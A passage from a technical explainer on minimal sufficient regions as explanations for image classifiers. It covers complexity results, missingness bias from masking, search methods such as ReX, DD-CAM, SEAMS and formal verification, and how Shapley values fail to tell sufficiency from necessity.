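Logicians call a minimal region of this kind an abductive explanation, or a prime implicant. Showing that the region guarantees the prediction requires a proof, which sampling cannot provide. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three inputs whose values are 0, 1 and 1. It fixes the second and third inputs and lets the first take any value from 0 to 1. Arithmetic on the network's weights then shows that the predicted class always scores between 46 and 55, and the other class between 15 and 22. These ranges do not overlap, so the two fixed inputs guarantee the prediction.

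Requiring the same output for every setting of the hidden pixels is extremely demanding for a photograph if the hidden area may contain anything, including a larger and clearer picture of another object. Bassan and colleagues therefore let the hidden pixels' values change only within a distance $\epsilon$ of the originals. If $\epsilon$ is small, these pixels look almost unchanged, and the proof shows only that the output withstands slight changes outside the region, not that the model can do without the rest of the image. Blacking out the rest usually changes the pixels by more than $\epsilon$, so it can still change the output despite the guarantee.

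The reverse also happens. When Bassan and colleagues tested regions from methods without proofs, most were not sufficient for every setting within $\epsilon$.

| Claim | How to check one region | Can adding pixels break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Holds for one fill | one run of the model | yes |
| Holds with high probability | many runs, for an estimate | yes |
| Holds for every allowed setting | a proof | no |

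### Why adding pixels can break a region

A sufficient region can stop being sufficient when more of the photograph becomes visible. Kelly and Chockler found an example in a photograph that a ResNet50 labels "ladybug". A small region is enough for the model to output "ladybug", but adding no more than 20 pixels from the same photograph changes the output to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the output is "ladybug" again. This is a counterexample to monotonicity, the property that a sufficient region stays sufficient as more of the image is revealed. Shitole and colleagues treat monotonicity as a reasonable assumption.

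A sufficient region can stop being sufficient when more pixels are revealed, because a revealed pixel may count against the class or in favour of a rival. Testing the region with one fill for the hidden pixels establishes sufficiency only for that picture, and revealing more pixels produces a different, untested picture.

The strongest sufficiency claim is monotone if the allowed values for each hidden pixel include its original value. This means that a sufficient region stays sufficient when more pixels are revealed. Revealing a pixel fixes it at its original value, which the proof already covers.

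When sufficiency is defined by probability, revealing more of an image can lower the chance that the model keeps its output. Suppose a model uses only two pixels, each with ten equally likely brightness levels, and outputs "peacock" unless the first is at its brightest and the second is not. In the photograph, both are at their brightest. If both are hidden and filled at random, the output is still "peacock" 91% of the time. Revealing the first pixel cuts this to 10%, because the second must now be filled at its brightest too.

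One remedy is to make monotonicity part of the definition. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* calls a region super-sufficient if every region that contains it is also sufficient. The ladybug region does not meet this stricter standard.

### How hard it is to find the smallest region

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the worst-case time needed to solve them grows with their size. A problem is tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. No such algorithm exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

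With a single fill, a region's sufficiency is easy to check, but its minimality is hard to check. A region of 20 patches contains more than a million smaller regions, and without monotonicity any of them might be sufficient. Kelly and Chockler cite a proof from *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that deciding whether a region is minimal and sufficient is co-NP-complete, so the problem is as hard as proving that an NP-hard search has no solution. Checking 1-minimality for this region takes only 20 further runs.

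The strongest claim is that no setting of the hidden pixels would change the model's prediction. How hard it is to find the smallest region that meets this standard depends on the model. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) summarises results showing that the problem is solvable in polynomial time for linear models, NP-hard for decision trees and $\Sigma_2^p$-hard for neural networks. Theorists believe the neural network case is harder than NP, because a solver has to find a region and also show that no setting of the hidden pixels changes the prediction.

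Finding a small region is harder still when sufficiency is probabilistic. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proves that deciding whether a $\delta$-sufficient region of a given size exists is NP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete for $1/2 \le \delta < 1$. The NP part comes from the number of possible regions, and the PP part from counting the fills that preserve the output. Sampling can estimate the share of fills that do so, but choosing the region remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a region within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha$ is any positive number. For a large image and a small $\alpha$, even that guarantee would be little better than returning the whole image.

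Even for decision trees, minimal sufficient regions are hard to find when the guarantee is probabilistic. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal region, or the smallest one, unless P = NP. With a full guarantee, a minimal region can be found by trying to remove one feature at a time, because monotonicity ensures that the result contains no smaller sufficient region. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) gives polynomial-time algorithms for decision trees and some similar models by requiring only that no single feature can be removed from the region.

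These results describe the worst case, and ordinary photographs may be easier. In practice, approximate methods find small sufficient regions in seconds but cannot rule out smaller ones.

### The fill problem

A sufficiency test runs the model on a picture unlike any it was trained on. For example, black squares covering most of a photograph add straight edges and flat areas that the model may treat as content. The resulting distortion of the model's output is called missingness bias.

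In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of blacking out small square patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For a photograph of a flatworm, a ResNet-50 output "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. Across the whole set, the outputs drifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph, even when the researchers blacked out the least important patches first.

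Some pixels in a minimal sufficient region may be there only to outweigh evidence the mask adds against the class. A mask can also support the class. For example, a region for "crossword puzzle" might be small because the mask's black squares supply part of the evidence.

Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they accept any number of patches. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of hidden patches before the first attention layer, so nothing had to replace them. ViT-S, a small transformer, then usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. Blacking out the pixels biased ViT-S more than deleting tokens did, but much less than it biased the ResNet.

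Despite its design, a transformer can still misclassify an image when irrelevant patches are blacked out. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes one fine-tuned to detect tumours in brain scans. It output "tumour" for the full scan, but "healthy" when irrelevant patches were blacked out and the tumour was left visible. By the usual test, the visible tumour would not be sufficient for the output "tumour".

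They measure the bias by comparing how often the model outputs each class before and after masking:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of complete images that the model assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ is the share after random masking. If a model classifies half of the complete scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. The bias can be zero even when masking causes errors, because errors in opposite directions can leave the shares unchanged.

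### Other fills and what they cost

Shitole and colleagues compared black fill with heavy blur on the ImageNet validation photographs, using VGGNet, a convolutional network. For any given number of patches, more photographs had a sufficient region of that size with blur than with black. They suspect that the edges of black areas lower the network's confidence. But blur also leaves some of the hidden content in place. Jain and colleagues found that people could still roughly identify photographs that were blurred all over, although their blur settings may differ from those of Shitole and colleagues. The regions could therefore be smaller because blur disturbs the network less, because the network can still use some of the hidden content, or both. In the ResNet, blur reduced missingness bias without removing it.

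A generative model can fill the hidden area with realistic content, which avoids hard edges. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* objects to using such models in explanations because one black box is then explaining another, and the generator's biases become hard to separate from the classifier's behavior. A good generator may also invalidate the test by restoring what was hidden. If only a peacock's head is visible, the generator is likely to fill in the body, including the tail, for the classifier to see.

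Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on photographs with half their patches blacked out, and the bias largely disappeared. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics cards. A larger drawback is that the retrained network is a different model, so a region that is sufficient for it may not be sufficient for the original. This matters less if people will use the retrained network instead of the original.

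Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a small linear layer that adjusts its class scores. They train the layer so that the prediction for a masked image matches the one for the complete image. In many of their medical tests, this reduced the bias from masking about as well as retraining, or better, and it did not harm accuracy. For 1,000 classes, however, the layer has about a million parameters and can overfit. Also, any sufficiency claim applies to the model and the layer together.

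Khadka and colleagues avoid choosing a colour for the masked region by setting units inside the network to zero, which they consider a natural value for absence. This requires access to the model's internals. The units are also coarser than pixels, so enlarging them into a heatmap blurs their location.

### Necessary and complete regions

A region is necessary if replacing it with a fill, while the rest of the photograph stays visible, changes the output. For the peacock classifier, the head is sufficient but not necessary, because the tail still gives a confidence of 0.8. The minimal necessary region contains both the head and the tail.

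Khadka and colleagues also call each unit of a minimal set necessary, which can mislead. They mean that the set is no longer sufficient without that unit, but the model may still classify the full image the same way without it. In a cut-out that shows only a peacock's head, the head is necessary in their sense, but the model still classifies the full photograph as a peacock when the head is removed.

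Under the strongest claim, every sufficient region must overlap every region whose alteration can change the output. If the two shared no pixels, the alteration would affect only hidden pixels, which under this claim cannot change the output. If sufficiency is tested with only a single fill, the two regions may not overlap. Kelly and Chockler prove the overlap for monotone classifiers, but their own classifier's behavior on the ladybug shows that it is not monotone.

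Kelly and Chockler call a region complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller region inside it is both. The model's output after this region is removed can be informative. Without the complete region, the model labelled the ladybug a "leaf beetle". It labelled a colobus monkey a guenon, another kind of monkey, after the region around the muzzle was hidden. This suggests that the network used the muzzle to identify the kind of monkey and the rest of the picture to recognise that it was a monkey.

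A 1-complete region must also reproduce the original confidence. Across three networks and three sets of photographs, the approximate sufficient regions averaged about 4% of the image, while the 1-complete regions averaged about 53%. Part of the difference comes from the stopping rule, which by default adds pixels until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places. Even so, the small regions clearly leave out much of what determines the confidence. Some of the added pixels lower the confidence; the washbasin's complete region had a confidence of 0.757, and bringing it back down to 0.6 took 82% of the photograph.

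*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* treats the two properties as matters of degree and searches for a region, up to a chosen size, that minimises

$$\alpha\,\big|f(x) - f_S(x)\big| + (1-\alpha)\,\big|f_{\bar S}(x) - f_{\varnothing}(x)\big|$$

Here $f_S$ is the average output when only $S$ keeps its original values, $f_{\bar S}$ is the average when only the rest of the image keeps them, and $f_{\varnothing}$ is the average when no part does. The first term is small if the region is sufficient. The second is small if removing the region leaves the model with no more than its baseline output. This is a stricter test of necessity than requiring the predicted class to change. The user sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to weight the two terms.

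With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a black fill, the peacock's head scores $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.45$, because the head alone nearly reproduces the output but removing it changes the output little. The head and tail together score 0. A search for sufficiency alone, limited to one patch, could return the head with an error of only 0.1, without showing that the tail would also have worked.

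## How is a minimal sufficient region found?

No program can test every region of a photograph, so practical methods test a small fraction and use the results to choose what to test next. Some methods remove parts of the image until nothing more can be removed without making the remaining region insufficient. Others rank the pixels and add them in order, or adjust a soft mask in small steps. A few replace the tests with proofs. Most methods return a sufficient region, but fewer guarantee that it is minimal, even in the weak sense that no single unit can be removed.

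### Removing one pixel at a time

The sufficient input subsets method of Carter and colleagues starts with the complete image and hides one pixel at a time. At each step, it tries hiding each remaining pixel, then permanently hides the one whose loss leaves the model's confidence highest. Once every pixel is hidden, it reveals them in reverse order until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

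With a threshold of 0.7 for the peacock classifier, the program hides the sky first because the confidence stays at 0.9. Hiding either the head or the tail next would lower it to 0.8. If the program hides the tail next and the head last, the head is the first part it restores. The head alone gives 0.8, which is above the threshold, so it is the first region. The program then keeps the head hidden and repeats the search on the rest of the photograph, where it finds the tail. The sky alone gives 0, so the search ends with two regions.

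Each region is 1-minimal, meaning that hiding any one of its pixels drops the confidence below the threshold. Suppose the program returns five pixels. When only those five were visible on the way down, it hid the one whose removal lowered the confidence least, and the confidence fell below the threshold. (Otherwise, the program would have stopped at four pixels on the way back.) Hiding any of the others would have lowered the confidence at least as much. If the model is not monotone, the five may still contain a smaller sufficient region.

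The drawback is that ranking $n$ pixels takes $n(n+1)/2$ runs of the model, which is about 308,000 for a 28 by 28 image of a digit and 1.26 billion for a 224 by 224 photograph. Ranking 196 patches instead of individual pixels takes about 19,000 runs.

### Ranking the pixels first

ReX, the tool from *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, gets its ranking much more cheaply by working from large areas to small ones. It cuts the image into four rectangles at random and runs the model on every combination of them. A rectangle's responsibility is

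$$r = \frac{1}{\text{number of rectangles in the smallest sufficient combination that contains it}}$$

A rectangle that is sufficient alone has responsibility 1, and two rectangles that are sufficient only together have 1/2 each. A combination counts only if every rectangle in it is needed, so a rectangle of empty sky gets 0.

ReX then cuts each important rectangle into four and repeats the test. If two rectangles are sufficient only together, it keeps one fully visible while it divides the other. The division stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same responsibility. The result depends heavily on where the first cuts fall. For instance, if the evidence lies in the centre of the image, all four rectangles may be equally necessary, and ReX has to start again with other cuts. By default, it averages the results of 20 random starts.

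ReX gets a region from this ranking by revealing pixels in order of responsibility until the model outputs the original class again. The number of model runs grows linearly with the number of pixels, and the whole procedure takes about 6 seconds per image on one graphics card. ReX needs only the model's top class, so it also works on models whose internals are secret.

The region is sufficient for the fill ReX used, but it may not be minimal, because ReX never removes a pixel after adding it. If ReX ranked the sky higher than the peacock's head, the region would contain both. Going back over the finished region to remove unnecessary pixels could correct this, but each pass would require one model run per pixel.

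The same last step can turn any graded map into a sufficient region, so we can compare the maps' rankings. The table gives the average region size on ImageNet photographs, as a percentage of the image.

| Source of the ranking | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-Large | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 3.4 | 62.8 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 4.9 | 22.5 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 6.2 | 33.6 |
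| Integrated gradients | 40.6 | 34.1 | 47.1 |

Integrated gradients does badly here, although its values add up exactly to the change in output. Its highest values are often on scattered pixels, which may not give the model enough to recognise anything. The vision transformer needs much larger regions than the two convolutional networks with every ranking, and the paper doesn't explain why.

ReX assumes that the most important pixels lie inside the most important rectangles. This assumption could fail when a few decisive pixels are surrounded by irrelevant ones. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* reports no such case in practice, but acknowledges that images altered to deceive a model might produce one.

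### Delta debugging

Programmers face a similar problem when a large input crashes a program and they want to find the small part that causes the crash. Delta debugging, a technique from 2002, tries removing large chunks of the input first, then smaller ones if that fails. DD-CAM applies it to a network's internal units, looking for a small set that preserves the predicted class instead of the crash. Each test sets some units to zero and takes little compute, because only the last part of the network has to run again.

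Khadka and colleagues illustrate the search with eight units, of which the network needs only units 2 and 4.

| Active units | Groups hidden in turn | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1–4, then 5–8 | the class survives without 5–8, so they go |
| 1 to 4 | 1–2, then 3–4 | the class changes both times, so the groups get smaller |
| 1 to 4 | 1 | the class survives, so 1 goes |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2–3, then 4 | the class changes both times, so the groups get smaller |
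| 2, 3, 4 | 2, then 3 | the class survives without 3, so it goes |
| 2, 4 | 2, then 4 | the class changes both times, so the search stops |

This takes 11 tests, which is no improvement over hiding the eight units one at a time. But when a network has hundreds of units and only a few matter, the first few tests can eliminate most of the units. For $M$ units, the number of tests grows like $M\log M$ in good cases and $M^2$ in the worst. The search stops only after each remaining unit has been hidden on its own and the class has changed every time, so the result is 1-minimal.

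DD-CAM uses a shortcut for networks such as ResNet-50, in which each feature map adds a separate amount to every class score. It hides each unit only once and drops the unit if the predicted class stays the same. A small example shows that this single pass does not give the same guarantee of 1-minimality, although Khadka and colleagues state that it does.

Suppose a model chooses between two classes, and the margin is the predicted class's score minus the other class's score. If three units add +2, +1 and −2.5 to the margin, the total is 0.5, so the prediction holds.

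1. Without the first unit, the margin is −1.5 and the class changes. The first unit stays.
2. Without the second, the margin is −0.5 and the class changes. The second unit stays.
3. Without the third, the margin is +3 and the class survives. The third unit goes.

The pass ends with the first two units, but the search could still drop either one, since the first alone gives a margin of +2 and the second +1. DD-CAM kept both only because the third unit was still counting against the class when it tested them. Negative contributions are normal in these networks, so the problem can also occur in practice. Repeating the pass until it drops nothing fixes this.

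After the search, DD-CAM builds a heatmap. It weights each surviving unit by how much the class score falls without it, adds the weighted units and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The search establishes only that the units are sufficient. The highlighted pixels may well not be, because each cell of a late feature map depends on a much larger part of the photograph than the spot it covers in the heatmap.

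The score that comes closest to testing the pixels is average drop, which measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only what the heatmap highlights. Khadka and colleagues computed it for 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. On convolutional networks that allow the shortcut, the average drop was 0.139 for DD-CAM and 0.153 for Grad-CAM. On the two vision transformers, it was 0.083 for DD-CAM and 0.138 for the next best method. Over six measures and three groups of networks, DD-CAM came first in 15 of 18 comparisons with seven related methods, though several of the leads were small. DD-CAM was also slower, taking 1.5 to 2 seconds per image, while Grad-CAM took a few hundredths of a second.

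They also compared heatmaps with the boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities in 1,000 chest X-rays. They measured overlap by intersection over union, which is the shared area divided by the combined area. DD-CAM scored 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the best rival and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. Even so, only about 31% of what DD-CAM highlighted lay inside the boxes. As with other overlap tests, a high score would not show that the network relied on the highlighted area.

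### Optimising a mask

If the mask may take values between 0 and 1, a program can improve it by gradient descent, which changes every value slightly in the direction that lowers a total cost, called the loss. Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game of 2017 works in this way. With a term for smoothness added, its loss is roughly

$$-f_c\big(m\odot x + (1-m)\odot r\big) + \lambda_1\sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 R(m)$$

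The first term rewards the model's confidence in class $c$ on the image made by mixing the photograph $x$ with the fill $r$ according to the mask $m$. The second penalizes every visible pixel. The third contains $R(m)$, which is large when neighbouring mask values differ a lot.

The user has to choose $\lambda_1$, and this choice can change which region is found. For the peacock, suppose each visible patch adds $\lambda_1$ to the loss. At $\lambda_1 = 0.05$, the best mask shows both the head and the tail, with a loss of $-0.9 + 0.1 = -0.8$. At 0.2, it shows only one of them, with a loss of $-0.8 + 0.2 = -0.6$. At 0.9, it shows nothing.

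Extremal perturbations (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removes this choice by fixing the area. It looks for the mask that gives the highest confidence while covering, say, 5% of the image, then repeats the search for other areas. The user takes the smallest area that reaches the confidence they want. That is easier to interpret than a value of $\lambda_1$, but the method still needs smooth masks.

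SEAMS, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, makes the area itself something to optimise. Each pixel has a positive number $u_i$, and its mask value is

$$M_i = \min\Big(1,\ \alpha\,\frac{u_i}{\bar u}\Big)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average over all pixels and $\alpha$ is the budget, the largest share of the image that the mask can show. The budget starts at 0.25. If all the $u_i$ are equal, every pixel is a quarter visible. When one $u_i$ grows, the average grows too and every other pixel fades, so the pixels compete for the budget. The finished masks are nearly black and white, although nothing in the method forces them to be.

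The model sees a composite of three pictures. Where the mask is 1, it shows the original photograph. Where the mask is 0, it shows a mixture of a heavily blurred copy, with weight $1-\alpha$, and a distractor, with weight $\alpha$. The distractor is the same photograph after strong rotation, swirling and recolouring, and it changes at every step. It stops the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive the blur. The loss is

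$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(A(\tilde x)) - g(x)\big\rVert^2 + 2\alpha$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the composite, $A$ is a random crop, rotation or change of colour, and $g$ is the output to preserve. The first term is a squared difference, so it also penalizes a region that makes the model more confident than the original photograph does.

The factor of 2 sets the trade-off between preserving $g$ and reducing the area. If $g$ is the model's confidence, a fall of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.01, the same as half a percent of the image. SEAMS therefore trades some confidence for a slightly smaller region. In a test on ten photographs, the budget for a small vision transformer shrank to 1.7% of the image on average, with a confidence of 0.93 when blur replaced the rest. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, the figures were 1.2% and 0.85. Preserving the model's internal summary took more of the image, 8.6% for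 the transformer and 2.8% for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

In a larger comparison, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and filled in the rest with ROAD's noisy blend. They then recorded ViT-B/16's confidence in the original class. DAVE and integrated gradients are graded maps, and iGOS++ is another mask optimiser.

| Method | Confidence with 10% of pixels | Seconds per image |
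|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74% | 49 |
| DAVE | 56% | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 51% | 1 |
| iGOS++ | 43% | 22 |
| Extremal perturbations | 24% | 40 |

This is good evidence that SEAMS finds regions with a lot of usable information, but weaker evidence that those regions are minimal. On 100 of the photographs, a run of 50 steps scored 80% and the full 500 steps only 73%. The longer run leaves a sparser mask, which ranks too few pixels to fill the 10% sensibly, so the test gives lower scores to masks that better meet the aim of being small.

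SEAMS also produces somewhat different masks on different runs. For the small transformer, masks from five random seeds had an average intersection over union of about 0.62. SEAMS does not check that the final region is minimal. A user who wants a sharp cut-out has to round each mask value to 0 or 1 and run the model again to see whether it still predicts the class.

### What the area and smoothness terms add

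A mask with a separate value for every pixel gives the optimiser about 50,000 numbers to adjust, which it can use to draw a fine pattern that raises the model's confidence without showing anything the model relied on in the photograph. Smoothness terms in the loss are meant to prevent this, but they also affect which mask is chosen, because a ragged mask can have a much higher loss than a smooth one that preserves the output equally well.

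Shape matters even more in Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, where the mask is the inside of a single closed outline. The outline has a centre and a radius that varies with the angle:

$$r(\theta) = r_0 + s\,\tanh\Big(\mathrm{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e^{ik\theta}\Big)$$

The constant $s$ limits how far the radius can stray from $r_0$. With $K = 5$ waves, 13 numbers describe the whole mask. The program adjusts them to minimise

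$$-\cos(e_p, e_o) + \cos(e_d, e_o) + \lambda_a\,\text{area} + \lambda_r\sum_k k^2|w_k|^2$$

where $e_o$ is the model's internal summary of the photograph, $e_p$ is the summary when blur replaces everything outside the outline, and $e_d$ is the summary when blur replaces everything inside. The cosine is 1 when two summaries point in the same direction. The first two terms therefore favour a region that is sufficient and whose removal also does damage. The last term penalises wiggles in the outline.

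The area weight $\lambda_a$ increases with the cosine similarity between $e_p$ and $e_o$, from 1 at a similarity of 0 to 5 once it reaches 0.8. The outline therefore shrinks substantially only after it contains enough evidence.

A straight line from the centre to any point of the region must stay inside it, so the region can have no holes or deep notches. If a network recognised a bus by its two wheels, a single outline would have to include the bodywork between them or leave a wheel out. Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the outlines may enclose uninformative pixels and fit elongated objects poorly. Their method allows several outlines at once, but the user has to choose how many. An oval around a dog's face does not mean that the network used an oval area, or that it used all of the face.

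The outlines tend to fall on objects. On 100 ImageNet photographs with DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, 81% of the outlined area lay within the annotated object, compared with 76% of the mask from extremal perturbations, an older method. With ResNet-50, the older method did slightly better, at 81% compared with 78% for the outlines. An outline took about 9 seconds to compute, and an extremal perturbations mask took about 6.

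It is unclear whether the outlines describe the models any better. Karimzadeh and colleagues also measured how well each explanation's values correlate with the fall in the model's output when the program disturbs the corresponding pixels. For DINO, they report two correlations, both close to zero. They emphasise that the 0.045 in the main text is positive, but the appendix gives −0.033 for the same case, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.118 to 0.051.

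### Searching with proofs

Verification tools can prove the strongest sufficiency claim. The standard search with such a tool starts with the whole image and goes through the pixels one at a time. It drops a pixel if the tool proves that the region is still sufficient without it, and keeps the pixel otherwise.

The same single pass fails for DD-CAM, but it works here because guaranteed sufficiency is monotone, so a pixel that must be kept at one step must also be kept at every later step. One pass gives a minimal region, provided the tool can decide every sufficiency check.

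Each question is NP-hard in the worst case, and there is one for every pixel. Bassan and colleagues reduce the work by asking about a smaller network, which they build by merging neurons that behave alike and replacing their outputs with a range wide enough to cover all of them. The smaller network's output is then also a range, which always contains the original network's output. If the predicted class has the highest score throughout that range, the proof also holds for the original network.

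If the predicted class doesn't stay ahead, the merging may be the cause. The program then runs the original network on the pixel values that seemed to change the class. If the class changes there too, the pixel being tested has to stay in the region. If not, the program splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. It can decide on most pixels while the network is still small.

Bassan and colleagues tested merging on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). It cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for objects, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. When they stopped both searches after 100 seconds, the average region for a digit was 204 of the 784 pixels with merging and 409 without.

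They also used the proofs to check methods that need less computation. Regions from sufficient input subsets were provably sufficient for 22% of the digits, 6% of the traffic signs and none of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For regions from Anchors, the figures were 25%, 17% and 3%. This is not a fault in either method, since neither guarantees a result for every setting.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, drop many pixels with one proof. This needs care, because two pixels can each be harmless alone and change the class together. Their program therefore computes a budget for each rival class, which is the amount of ground the rival can gain before it might overtake. It also computes the most that each pixel could contribute to that gain. Suppose the budget is 10 and two pixels could contribute 6 and 7. Either can go, but not both, since 13 exceeds the budget. In symbols, the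 program may drop a set $A$ of pixels if

$$\max_{i\neq c}\Big(b_i + \sum_{j\in A} c_{ij}\Big) \le 0$$

where $-b_i$ is the budget for rival $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is the most that pixel $j$ could contribute to it.

Finding the largest such set is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. FAME builds the set greedily, always adding the pixel that uses the smallest share of any budget. In a single round, this method was 9 to 12 times as fast as an exact solver, and its regions were on average no more than about nine pixels larger. After each round, FAME recomputes the budgets with tighter bounds, and it can then often leave more pixels out of the region.

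The bounds are conservative, so FAME sometimes keeps pixels that an exact proof could show are unnecessary. An exact tool can then remove them. The table compares FAME with VERIX+, an earlier method that uses exact proofs and tests half of the remaining pixels at a time. Each cell gives the average region size and time.

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
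| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

For three of the four networks, FAME's regions were smaller on average than those of VERIX+, although VERIX+ guarantees minimality and FAME on its own does not. This is possible because a minimal region need not be the smallest. The order in which a search considers the pixels determines which minimal region it finds.

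### The distance to large models

The networks in these proofs are tiny. The fully connected network for digits has two hidden layers of 10 neurons and about 8,000 parameters, the numbers that a network learns. ViT-B/16, an ordinary vision transformer by today's standards, has 86.6 million, more than 10,000 times as many. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced regions for a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with a little over 100,000 parameters. They believe these are the first formal explanations for a network of that kind.

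Image size adds to the problem. The search by Bassan and colleagues takes 2.8 hours for a traffic sign image of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 10 seconds per pixel. At that rate, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take almost six days, and the questions would certainly be harder to answer for a large network.

Faster verification tools would help, but large networks may also be too sensitive to pixel changes for much to be proved about them. In the proofs for digits and traffic signs, each hidden pixel could change by only 5% and 1% of the brightness range, respectively, yet the regions often covered between a sixth and a third of the image. Boumazouza and colleagues note that, on ImageNet, even networks trained to resist small changes may be provably robust only when the changes are confined to a few pixels. For such a network, a region with a full guarantee would cover almost the entire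 photograph.

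## What does each kind of explanation leave out?

A photograph cut into 49 patches can be masked in about 563 trillion ways, and a complete account of how a classifier treats the photograph would give its output for every mask. A graded map reduces these outputs to 49 numbers. A minimal sufficient region gives the output for one mask, along with the fact that no smaller region inside it is sufficient. With four patches there are only 16 masks, few enough to see exactly what each explanation leaves out.

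### Three classifiers

Take a photograph with patches A, B, C and D, and three invented classifiers that output either 1 or 0:

- Classifier 1 outputs 1 if C is visible, or if A and B both are.
- Classifier 2 outputs 1 if C is visible together with A or B.
- Classifier 3 outputs 1 only if C is visible.

All three output 1 for the full photograph, and D never makes a difference. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for how visible each patch is, from 0 to 1, the classifiers are

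$$f_1 = c + ab - abc \qquad f_2 = ac + bc - abc \qquad f_3 = c$$

The Shapley values follow from these formulas. A term such as $ab$ contributes only when all its patches are visible, and the Shapley value splits it equally among them, a standard result that *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) restates. In classifier 1, C gets 1 from the first term and loses 1/3 to the last, which leaves 2/3. A and B each get $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$. In classifier 2, C gets $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/3 = 2/3$, and A and B again get 1/6 each.

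Integrated gradients gives the same values. Along the straight path from everything hidden to everything visible, $a$, $b$ and $c$ all equal the same number $t$. The value of C is then

$$\int_0^1 (1 - t^2)\,dt = \frac{2}{3} \ \text{ in classifier 1} \qquad \int_0^1 (2t - t^2)\,dt = \frac{2}{3} \ \text{ in classifier 2}$$

and the value of A is $\int_0^1 (t - t^2)\,dt = 1/6$ in both.

So classifiers 1 and 2 have identical maps, in which C has a value of 2/3, far above A and B. The maps don't show that the two classifiers depend on C differently. Classifier 1 outputs 1 when only C is visible, but also when C is hidden and A and B are visible, so C is sufficient but not necessary. Classifier 2 outputs 0 in both cases, because it needs C together with at least one other region.

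| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of A, B, C, D | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Drop in output when A, B, C or D alone is hidden | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Output with only C visible | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output with only C hidden | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal sufficient regions | {C}, {A, B} | {A, C}, {B, C} | {C} |
| Minimal necessary regions | {A, C}, {B, C} | {C}, {A, B} | {C} |

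The two maps match because classifier 2 outputs 1 for a set of patches exactly when hiding that set would make classifier 1 output 0. Game theorists call such a pair duals, and *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) cites a proof that a game and its dual always have the same Shapley values. This can be desirable in the study of voting, where *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (2026) takes as one of its axioms that a voter's power should be the same whether it comes from helping a coalition to win or from helping to block one. For a classifier, however, it means that Shapley values don't distinguish patches that are enough for an output from patches that are needed for it.

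Some graded maps partly reflect the difference between the two classifiers. With the LIME weights used earlier for the peacock, C gets 0.36 in classifier 1 and 0.96 in classifier 2, while A and B get 0.16 in both. But C is the brightest patch in both maps, and a user would need to know LIME well to work out why its value is lower in classifier 1.

### Redundancy

Either of two separate sets of patches is enough to produce Classifier 1's output. Hiding any one patch therefore doesn't change the output, and a map made by hiding one patch at a time is blank. A gradient map of the full photograph is also blank, because the gradient for C is $1 - ab = 0$ and the gradient for A is $b(1 - c) = 0$. Someone who took these maps at face value would conclude that nothing in the photograph matters.

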